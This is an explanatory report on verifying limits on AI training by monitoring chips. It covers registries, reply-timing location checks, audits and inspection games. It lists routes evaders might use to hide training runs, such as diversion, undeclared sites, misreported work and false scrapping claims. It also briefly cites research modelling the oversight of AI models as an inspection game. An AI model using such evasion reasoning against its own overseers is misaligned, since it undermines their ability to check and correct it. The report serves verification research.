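# Monitoring AI compute with several tools at once: chip registries, financial audits, supply-chain intelligence and inspections

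## What compute monitoring has to detect

Compute monitoring means tracking the specialised processors that train AI models, in order to learn who is training what, and where. To train the largest models, a developer has to buy or rent thousands of processors, put them in large buildings and supply them with megawatts of electricity, all of which leaves traces. Governments already follow some of these traces to enforce export controls. Researchers have proposed following more, so that a country or a group of countries could limit training and check that developers comply. Because every known tool misses something, the proposals combine several. It is still unclear how much a combination raises the chance of detecting a secret training run and the cost of hiding one.

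The verifier is the body that checks compliance, which may be an export-control agency, a national regulator or an inspectorate under a treaty. The evader is whoever tries to break a rule without being detected, which may be a company, a smuggling ring or a state. Concealed training is a training run that breaks a rule and is hidden from the verifier by the evader.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons to monitor chips rather than the data, algorithms and skilled people that training also requires. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that can be counted and withheld. Few companies make chips, and large clusters of them are hard to overlook. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is less optimistic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation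 of AI* quotes the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs are general-purpose.

### AI chips and the size of a training run

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei design competing chips. Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these calculations at once. In 2023 a chip of this class cost between $10,000 and $40,000, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk.

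A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one such arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training compute. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs thousands of chips to finish within a year. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip achieves 40% of its peak, the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A single H100 would need nearly 8,000 years, and 30,000 of them would need 96 days. Because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, developers normally put them close together and join them with fast cables. Training across distant sites is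 possible, but the connections are slower, so training takes longer and is less efficient.

How many chips a verifier must look for depends on the rule's threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them would forbid training above a specific size, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. The same arithmetic converts each limit into a number of chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts (MW) converts that number into electricity demand.

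| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 96-day run | Approximate power | Where this size matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 300 | 0.3 MW | Lowest limit among the proposals |
| 10^25 | 3,000 | 3 MW | Threshold in the EU's AI Act |
| 10^26 | 30,000 | 30 MW | Most Claude models of 2026 fall below it |
| 10^27 | 300,000 | 300 MW | Highest limit among the proposals |

These are rough figures, and an evader could use half the chips for twice as long. The power column may also be too low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which for 10,000 H100s at 700 watts each comes to 14 MW. The EU threshold is already law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the Act places requirements on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include models trained with more than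 10^25 FLOP. The Act does not forbid such training.

The third row reflects a disclosure from December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer reported in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the year's Claude models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models may well have used more, and that what matters is the compute at which dangerous abilities appear. His reply reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because better algorithms make any given ability achievable with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect limits to have to fall over time for this reason.

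Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and networking, which also affect training speed, but it gives a sense of scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's stock at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. The world total is therefore near 20 million, and a cluster of 30,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.15% of it.

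### The supply chain

The AI chip supply chain has the fewest companies at its start. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep them running, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. Processor and memory are then packaged into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. They conclude that monitoring production is feasible, and that in the worst case governments could halt it.

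After packaging, vendors often deliver chips to companies that assemble servers, and the assemblers sell to data-centre operators directly or through distributors and resellers. A chip can change hands several times, and the vendor may know only the first buyer. Epoch AI notes that a chip may not be used in a data centre until weeks or months after delivery.

Ownership is also concentrated, though less so than manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The rest belongs to many others, including dozens of smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips.

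AI chips are often used by companies that don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, so even a perfect list of owners would not show who was training what. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-known developers together probably use less than half of the world total, which leaves a lot of capacity with less familiar users.

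### Completeness and correctness

Most monitoring schemes start from a declaration in which the owner tells the verifier which chips it has, where they are and what they are used for. Asterisk described an early version in 2023, in which anyone with a large number of chips would register a training run in advance, and the data centre might file its own notice as a cross-check.

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a company declares two data centres with 40,000 chips and says it uses them to answer customers' queries. The declaration is correct if the company uses those chips as it says, and complete if it left out no other chips. The terms come from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors ask the same questions about uranium and plutonium. A verifier could inspect both data centres every day and find nothing wrong without learning whether the company has a third.

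*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between declared and undeclared uses of large-scale compute, defined as thousands of chips running for several months. It counts unreported work at a known data centre as undeclared use, whereas this report treats it as a failure of correctness because the verifier knows where the chips are.

Completeness is the harder of the two. Koopmanschap and Barten write that without a way to find hidden sites, a regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the company that owns them, but its catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the total. Epoch compiled that catalogue by searching open sources for large sites, and a government with legal powers could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think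 further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

### Three ways to conceal training

The first way is diversion, in which a chip goes to a buyer or place other than the one approved. A trading company might order servers for a data centre in one country and then ship them to another. The paperwork describes a lawful sale, and the breach happens after the vendor has been paid.

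An evader can also leave an existing site out of its declaration. It may have bought the chips lawfully, years before the rule existed. Because the chips don't move, there is no suspicious shipment to detect, and the verifier has to find the undeclared building.

The remaining option is forbidden work at a declared site. The verifier knows the address and the number of chips, but the operator misstates what the chips are doing. The operator might report that it is serving a chatbot while it trains a new model, or split one large run into jobs that each fall below the limit. Renting makes this easier because a developer can spread the work over several cloud companies or jurisdictions.

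Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem almost the same way, into uncontrolled acquisition of new chips, hidden capacity, and escape from control at monitored facilities. Their acquisition category is broader than diversion because it starts at the factory and includes secret chip plants, which they consider infeasible today. They point out that diverted chips need somewhere to run, so each successful diversion can add to an undeclared site. If a verifier could track every new chip from the factory onwards, it would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. They expect that search to be the first part to fail as limits fall, because smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more of those to rule out.

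### The tools

Several tools track the chips or the money. A chip registry records each AI chip's identity, owner and location, and someone must update it when a chip moves or changes owner. A location check confirms where a chip is after its sale, for instance by timing its replies to trusted servers. In supply-chain intelligence, analysts use informants and customs, company, shipping and procurement records to infer where chips went. A financial audit compares a company's purchases, assets and bills with the chips it has declared.

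Physical sensing uses evidence about the site. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its cooling equipment, and electricity records can show a heavy load that hardly varies between day and night. Chip telemetry consists of readings from the chips or from devices next to them, such as logs, power draw and network traffic. A verifier compares these readings with the work the operator has declared.

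Other tools depend on people. In an inspection, the verifier's staff enter a site to count chips and check how they are used. In interviews, they question employees, hoping that a false account will show inconsistencies. A whistleblower programme protects employees who report a violation, and sometimes rewards them.

| Tool | Diverted chips | Undeclared site | Forbidden work at a declared site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
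| Chip registry | Yes | Partly | No |
| Location check | Yes | Partly | No |
| Supply-chain intelligence | Yes | Partly | No |
| Financial audit | Partly | Partly | No |
| Satellite images | No | Yes, if large | No |
| Electricity records | No | Partly | Partly |
| Chip telemetry | No | No | Yes |
| Inspections | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Partly | Partly | Partly |

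"Partly" means that the tool can supply a clue but can't settle the matter. A registry may show that 5,000 chips are missing, but not where they are. Inspectors can visit a suspicious warehouse only after something has made them suspect it. People come closest to covering every kind of violation, since an employee might know about any of them. Baker and colleagues see a use for interviews and whistleblowers across all their verification goals, but they call the effectiveness of both unclear because it depends on how many people know, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

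No tool in the table has a full "yes" in every column. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that each of their six layers of verification, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. But their layers are broader than the tools in the table because each one combines a separate mechanism for every goal. Many of the technologies involved also do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

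### Export controls and limits on training

People discuss these tools in two settings, and evidence from one does not always carry over to the other.

The first is the enforcement of export controls, which is happening now. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and its agencies look for chips that get there anyway. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants charged in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. The same statement describes a continuing investigation of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, in which officials have used several tools in turn. Monitoring for possible diversion raised the first suspicion in 2024. Investigators then asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June 2025 American agents and Singaporean police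 checked the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Chip Security Act, an American measure on location checks for exported chips, also concerns export controls. Investigators mainly try to establish where a chip went and who controls it. What the chip computes is secondary, so this enforcement does little to detect forbidden work at declared sites.

The other setting is verification of a limit on training, which so far exists only as a proposal. The limit could be domestic, with a regulator checking companies under its own law, or international, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Demand for such a system has grown. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).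 The signers do not set a limit themselves, but they want Washington to back international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A training limit is harder to verify than an export control because the verifier has to detect all three forms of concealment, including work on chips that their owner bought legally and never moved. Under a treaty, the evader may also be a government, which, unlike a smuggling ring, can refuse entry to inspectors, falsify electricity records and threaten whistleblowers.

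## How imperfect checks combine in theory

A layer is one monitoring tool with its own source of evidence, used alongside others. Its detection probability is the chance that it flags a violation when one occurs. A false alarm is a flag on a party that has complied. Nobody has measured these rates for a full system that verifies a training limit, because no such system exists yet. Theory can still show how the rates would combine and which matter most.

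### Independent layers

Layers are independent if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the others any more likely. The chance that all of them miss a violation is then the product of their separate miss probabilities, and the chance that at least one detects it is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the detection probability of the first layer, p₂ that of the second, and so on.

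In an invented example, four layers of monitoring might expose a company's undeclared data centre. Supply-chain intelligence detects 35% of such sites, a chip registry 30%, financial audits 25% and electricity records 20%. Their probabilities of missing a site are 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, which multiply to 0.273. So together the four layers detect about 73% of undeclared sites, more than twice as many as the best layer alone.

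The gains shrink as the verifier adds layers. Supply-chain intelligence starts at 35%, the registry raises the total to 55%, audits raise it to 66%, and electricity records raise it to 73%. The last layer adds only seven points because it can help only with the third or so of sites that the others have missed.

The same arithmetic applies to one layer over time. A layer with a 2% chance of detecting a training run on any given day would detect a 96-day run 86% of the time if each day's result were independent of the others. The results would rarely be independent, because an analyst who mistakes a building where a run is under way for a warehouse on the first day will probably keep making the same mistake.

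### Shared failure

A shared failure is a single cause that makes several layers fail at once. In the example, the registry, the auditors and the supply-chain analysts may all rely on invoices from the same trading company. If those invoices are forged, all three layers fail together. If the evader is a government, it could falsify the electricity records too.

Suppose that a shared failure disables all four layers in 30% of cases, and that they work independently in the other 70%. Combined detection then falls from 72.7% to about 51% (0.7 × 0.727). Adding more layers with the same weakness can't raise detection above 70%, because they would all fail in the same 30% of cases.

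This calculation treats each layer's detection rate as its performance when it is not blinded. If testers had instead averaged over all cases, the rates of 35%, 30%, 25% and 20% would already include the shared failures, and the combined figure would be 61%. Either way, 73% is too high. Testing one layer at a time would not reveal the error, because it comes from how often the layers miss the same case.

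In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya makes protection against such failures a design requirement. The devices that record a data centre's network traffic should ideally come from separate supply chains, and the verifier should compare their outputs. Auditors can apply the same idea to paper records by getting payment data from a bank rather than from the trading company.

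### When evasion pays

Whether a given detection probability is high enough depends on what the evader could win and lose. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes a condition for this from Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified*, a book on the mathematics of verification. A rational evader goes ahead only if the chance of detection times the penalty is less than the chance of escape times the gain. Rearranged, evasion pays when

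P < gain / (gain + penalty)

To deter a violation, the verifier needs a detection probability of at least 50% if the gain equals the penalty, and at least 75% if the gain is three times the penalty. In general, a detection probability of P deters violations that gain up to P / (1 − P) times the penalty. The table applies this formula to the invented example, with and without the shared failure.

| Layers in use | Detection if independent | Largest gain deterred (× penalty) | Detection with shared failure | Largest gain deterred (× penalty) |
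| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply-chain intelligence | 35% | 0.54 | 25% | 0.32 |
| Adding the registry | 55% | 1.2 | 38% | 0.62 |
| Adding audits | 66% | 1.9 | 46% | 0.86 |
| Adding electricity records | 73% | 2.7 | 51% | 1.0 |

The strongest single layer deters an evader only if the gain from evading is less than about 0.54 times the penalty, while all four layers together deter gains of up to about 2.7 times the penalty. Later layers add less detection than earlier ones but at least as much deterrence, because when the chance of escape is already small, reducing it slightly further greatly increases the gain that can be deterred relative to the penalty.

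Shared failure reduces the chance of detection by less than a third, but it reduces the largest gain the checks can deter by more than half. If the verifier could cut shared failure from 30% of cases to 10%, the four layers would deter gains of up to 1.9 times the penalty. Adding a fifth layer that detected 40% of violations but had the same weakness as the others would raise that limit only to 1.4 times the penalty.

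These thresholds are less exact than they look. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) warns that in many applications analysts can estimate gains and losses only very roughly or not at all. Parshall calls the detection target largely a political decision and argues that it should depend on how the evader sees the risk and reward. Someone who expects a frontier model to bring enormous benefits will accept a higher risk of detection.

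The condition also assumes that an evader loses the gain when the verifier detects the violation. That may not be true of concealed training, because the trained model is a file that the evader can copy and hide. If the verifier detects the violation only after the run has ended, the evader keeps the gain and risks only the penalty. A detection probability of 73% then deters gains of up to 0.73 times the penalty, instead of 2.7 times.

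Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this timing into a model of two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. In Gan's illustrative example, a country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and resumes development. A country that cheats can gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so a detection probability of about 32% (0.7/2.2) is enough to deter cheating. Gan points out that a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time at that level of monitoring.

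The rival also has to detect the violation before the cheating country catches up. At the start of Gan's pause, catching up takes the weaker country 12 months. After two years of compliance it takes only 5.7 months, because both countries' stocks of compute have kept growing. If the verifier kept working at the same rate, its chance of detecting the violation in time would fall from 32% to about 17%. More monitoring could make up for this, but only to a point. At the start of the pause, the two countries would not pay for more than about a 49% chance of timely detection, because the monitoring needed for a higher chance would cost them more than they gain from the agreement.

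### False alarms

So far the verifier has acted on any flag from any layer, which burdens honest parties. Suppose there are 10,000 honest sites and each of the four layers also flags 2% of them by mistake, independently of the others. An honest site passes all four layers with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so about 776 sites receive at least one false alarm.

Requiring two flags reduces false alarms to about 23, but it also reduces detection to about 30%, because 42% of violations in the example trigger exactly one flag. Under this rule, the four layers together detect fewer violations than supply-chain intelligence does alone.

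A verifier can do better by treating a flag from an inexpensive check as a reason to look more closely. Suppose, again using invented rates, that it inspects every flagged case and confirms 90% of the real violations and 1% of the false alarms.

| Rule for acting | Violations detected | Honest sites wrongly accused, of 10,000 | Largest gain deterred (× penalty) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest layer alone | 35% | 200 | 0.54 |
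| Any one flag | 73% | 776 | 2.7 |
| At least two flags | 30% | 23 | 0.44 |
| Any one flag, then an inspection | 65% | 8 | 1.9 |

Follow-up inspections remove nearly all of the false accusations and still confirm most of the flagged violations. The verifier has to inspect 776 honest sites, which is a lot of work but far less than inspecting all 10,000. The benefit is greatest when violations are rare. If there were ten violating sites in addition to the honest ones, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be genuine, but nearly half of the accusations made after inspections would be correct.

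The follow-up must use different evidence from the flag, because an inspector who only rereads the forged invoices will reach the same wrong conclusion as the auditor. Two checks can also make the same mistake without any deception. If a company moves its servers after a merger, for example, both the registry check and the audit might flag it wrongly, so in practice a two-flag rule would probably produce more than 23 false alarms.

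False alarms also make compliance less attractive. Avenhaus and Krieger model this as a loss to an honest party whenever the inspectorate wrongly accuses it. With their payoffs, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises to (gain + expected loss from false alarms) / (gain + penalty). In the four-layer example, if the verifier imposed the full penalty after any flag, the largest gain deterred would fall modestly, from 2.7 times the penalty to 2.4. The greater danger is that honest parties would leave the agreement.

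### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have studied a similar kind of cheat. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) consider parties who want to compute a joint result without revealing their private data to one another. Designers had usually assumed either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the protocol but tries to learn more than they should, or a malicious one, who may do anything. Aumann and Lindell add the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. A protocol against such an opponent can let some cheating succeed, as long as it exposes any attempt to cheat with at least a set probability, which they call the deterrence factor.

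One of their protocols uses an imperfect check of this kind. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation. The other opens all but one to check them, then uses the remaining copy. A cheat who corrupts one copy escapes only if that copy stays closed. With three copies and a related safeguard for the inputs, the deterrence factor is one half, and with ten copies it is about nine tenths. Most protocols that could withstand malicious parties were too inefficient to use in practice.

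Cankaya applies the idea to AI compute. A covert attacker fails if it is caught even once, whereas an openly hostile one can keep trying. The verifier can therefore add layers of checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. This works only if the evader has a strong reason to stay hidden. A government that already plans to leave the agreement when discovered has less to lose.

Cankaya also raises the objection that flags are often ambiguous. When a data centre's records don't match, the cause may be cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the evaluation software. An evader who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. In the four-layer example, if an evader could explain away half of its flags, the effective detection probability would be 36%, and the four layers would deter little more than the best one does alone. But Cankaya expects that false positives would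 quickly destroy the agreement if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand, so that both sides know its usual errors, and agreeing on a procedure for investigating the rest. Each step of the procedure would require more disclosure, and the last would have to establish whether the cause was error or malice. The working paper leaves open how to design a procedure that both sides would accept. The problem is worst for layers that depend on statistical patterns. Physical evidence, such as a hall containing 3,000 undeclared chips, is harder to explain away as a software fault.

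### Inspection games

The calculations above assume that the evader has already chosen how to cheat, but in practice it can study the verifier and choose accordingly. Game theorists model this with inspection games, in which a verifier with limited resources faces a party that may break a rule, and each side chooses its best response to the other. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms-control problems in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

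Suppose, in another invented example, that an evader can either build a hidden site or do forbidden work at a declared one. The verifier would detect 60% of hidden sites if it spent its whole budget on them, or 30% of the forbidden work at declared sites if it spent everything there, and detection is proportional to spending. An equal split gives detection rates of 30% and 15%, so the evader chooses the declared site. The verifier does best by spending two thirds of its budget on declared sites, where its tools are weaker, because detection is then 20% on both routes and the evader gains nothing by switching.

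How well a monitoring system deters evasion therefore depends on the route where evaders are least likely to be caught. The four layers in the earlier example detect 73% of undeclared sites, but that doesn't help if an evader can train at a declared site without being caught. Baker and colleagues write that a regime is "only as robust as its weakest completion of a subgoal".

The evader can respond to timing as well. Suppose a verifier can make only one visit in two months, and an evader wants to commit one violation, with a penalty as large as the reward. If the visit is predictable, the evader uses the other month. The verifier's best plan, from a formula in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), is to visit in the first month with a probability of one third and otherwise in the second. The verifier usually waits because the evader can cheat without risk once the visit is over.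 This plan cuts the evader's expected gain to a third of the reward.

Random timing helps less if the evader can wait and watch. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a year with three possible dates for a single visit, followed by a thorough check at the end. If the evader has to fix its plan at the start of the year, the best random schedule detects a violation after 1.83 quarters on average. If the evader can wait to see whether the visit has happened, the average rises to 2 quarters, the same as for a visit at a fixed date in the middle of the year.

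Higher penalties can also have less effect than the deterrence condition suggests. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which uses an inspection game to study the oversight of AI models, describes a result known as the "paradox of penalties". Suppose that a check costs the verifier 1 unit and always exposes a violation, and that exposing one is worth 20 units. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5% of parties are cheating. The violation rate settles at 5%, because the verifier checks less when cheating is rarer, which lets it grow, and checks more when cheating is more common, which reduces it. A heavier penalty lets the verifier check less often but leaves the violation rate the same. Researchers have debated whether the result holds in repeated games and in games with more players.

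The paradox arises because the verifier is free to relax when violations become rare. Von Stengel shows that if the verifier instead commits in advance to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally for as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that a verifier is well placed to commit because it can announce its plan and keep to it, whereas a party that intends to cheat cannot. For compute monitoring, this is a reason to write the number of inspections and their budget into the agreement. Another option is to delegate the checks to a separate body that is rewarded for doing them, though *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that this creates room for collusion.

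### Detection and the cost of evasion

Besides raising the chance of detection, layers can make evasion harder. Avoiding one layer often takes money or time, and it may make the evader easier to detect through another. In Parshall's example, hidden chips run day and night and therefore stand out in electricity data. An evader could run them for only half the day to look like an ordinary business, but would then get half the computing or need twice as many chips and sites. Small sites are less conspicuous, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP on groups of 16 chips would need about 130 host sites, and each additional host brings in more people who might talk.

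The evader pays these costs whether or not the verifier detects anything. In the four-layer example, when the gain is three times the penalty, evasion is still worth 0.09 of the penalty on average, so detection alone doesn't quite deter it, but a small extra cost would. If the shared failure is present, the extra cost would have to be 0.96 of the penalty. The weaker the detection, the larger these costs must be to make evasion unprofitable.

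The detection effect fails if the layers share a weakness, if the evader has a route they don't cover, or if nobody acts on the flags. It also fails when the gain from evasion is so large that no available penalty can outweigh it, as may happen if a government expects a decisive military advantage.

The cost effect fails if one trick defeats several layers. A front company with convincing accounts might satisfy the registry, the auditors and the customs analysts with one deception. The layers would then fail together, so a single weakness can undermine both effects. Costs also matter less to a rich evader, since a sum that would ruin a smuggling ring may be trivial for a state. Practice can lower costs too. Cankaya notes that an attacker could secretly test its methods on a replica of the verification equipment and use only those that had proved reliable. Cankaya argues that the attacker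 would still have to get past every layer at the same time, on every attempt.

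## Chip registries and location checks

Shavit (2023) is an early proposal for a chip registry. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on it for a scheme that tracks every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production.

### How a registry would work

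A chip's first registry entry comes from the factory, where the manufacturer gives the chip an identity. A printed serial number is weak identification because smugglers already relabel chips before shipping them on to China, according to a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An electronic identity is harder to fake. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which a vendor of location checks co-wrote, describes a secret key that sits in a protected part of the chip and never leaves it. To test the chip, a verifier sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key. The verifier then checks the signature against a public key on file. The factory's entry would therefore include that public key as well as the chip's model and date of manufacture.

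Each later sale or move adds an entry, so a chip may have several entries before anyone switches it on. If the seller and the buyer must both report a sale, both would have to lie to create a false entry, and a chip that nobody reports receiving stands out quickly.

The registry's keeper then checks the entries against production totals. A chip is unaccounted for if it left the factory but isn't recorded as in use, in storage or transit, scrapped, or lost. Suppose factories make 1,000,000 chips in a year, and the registry shows 930,000 installed, 45,000 in warehouses or on the way, and 15,000 scrapped or lost. The missing 10,000 are only 1% of production, but if they are as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

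The production total also needs a second source. TSMC could report how many processors it packaged, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory could report how many memory stacks they delivered. Each chip model uses a fixed number of stacks, so a packaging plant that hid part of its output would have to explain where the extra memory went.

Falsely reporting chips as lost or scrapped is an obvious way to cheat a registry. An operator with 40,000 working chips could claim that 5% of them fail each year. After eighteen months it would have 3,000 working chips missing from the registry, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 96 days. To prevent this, the registry could require owners to return dead chips to the manufacturer or destroy them in front of a witness. Theft and fires would still leave some losses that nobody can confirm, but a verifier could compare each operator's reported losses with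 those of similar operators.

### How many chips public sources can account for

Epoch AI searched public sources and traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the remaining 4.5 million into about 1.12 million counted in a total for China and 3.36 million that belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Even among the traced chips, at least 12.6 million have no known site, because the data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only about 3 million. A verifier could ask the owners where those chips are, but between hundreds of thousands and millions of other chips have no known owner. If one evader held 1% of the 3.36 million chips in the mixed group, and they were about as fast as H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months.

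A new registry would start with the same gap, because chips already sold would enter it only if their owners declared them or someone found them. These older chips would make up a smaller share of the world's stock as production grew. If the stock doubled every year, for example, they would make up a quarter of it after two years. But an evader's ability to break a limit on training depends on how many chips it has, whatever their share of the world total. Thirty thousand unregistered old chips could still train a model until they wore out.

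A registry built on the records of TSMC and American vendors would also miss chips made outside that supply chain, including all those made in Chinese factories. Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips in China, and in 2025 Transformer mentioned reports that China was trying to triple its production the following year. China might open its factories to a registry under a treaty it had signed, but it has no reason to open them to help enforce American export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter regime in which governments halt production at any plant they can't track.

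A registry that records every chip at the factory may not show the real customer. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). If the allegation is right, a registry could have counted those chips correctly at the factory but listed the front companies as the buyers.

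### Timing a chip's reply

The most promising location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time *t*. Nothing travels faster than light, so the distance *d* between the chip and the server can't be more than

d = c × t / 2

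where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways. Light in glass fibre is slower, at about 200 km per millisecond, which gives a tighter estimate.

| Round-trip time | Farthest the chip can be | Farthest along a straight fibre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | 1,200 km |
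| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Suppose a company declares that its chips are at a data centre in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, more than 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A reply within 12 ms proves that the chip isn't in Hainan, because even light in a vacuum would take longer to make the round trip. A signal through a perfectly straight fibre would take at least 19 ms, and real cables take longer routes. A verifier who wants proof should still use the speed of light in a vacuum, because a well-funded evader could send signals by radio, which is faster than fibre.

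An evader can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. A fast reply therefore rules out distant places, while a slow one may only reflect a busy network. Using several landmarks narrows the possible area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The technique predates the concern about AI chips. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes two systems that time messages from trusted machines to check whether a computer is inside a given region.

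Satellite positioning is more precise than reply timing but less suitable, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that reply timing is precise enough to help enforce export controls. Precision matters most near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to prove that a chip hadn't crossed the border, and ordinary delays in the network and the chip could easily use up that time.

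The scheme depends on the secret key. A smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to answer for chips that are now in China, but it couldn't sign the replies without the chips' keys. It would have to forward each message to China and back, and the delay would reveal that the chips had moved. Extracting the keys or bribing whoever runs the landmarks would defeat the check.

A smuggler could also disconnect the chips. Suppose that 1% of chips that haven't been smuggled are offline at any check. Out of a million exported chips, about 10,000 would be offline for innocent reasons, and another 3,000 smuggled chips might go unnoticed. The registry makes the smuggled chips easier to find because it links each chip to a buyer. If 3,000 chips sold to one trading company have all been offline for a month, maintenance is an unlikely explanation. IAPS recommends combining reply timing with a central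 registry.

The cost estimates vary but are low. IAPS expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reported another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower estimate seems plausible only if existing servers can do much of the checking, as they did in a demonstration that used Google's cloud to check H100s. Even the highest annual figure is about the price of 400 chips at $30,000 each.

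### The CSET study

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The report compares five categories of tracking methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, reply timing and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

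The study judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and reply timing met all four criteria. In an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explained that every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. A video, for instance, could fail on security by showing real chips that belong to someone else.

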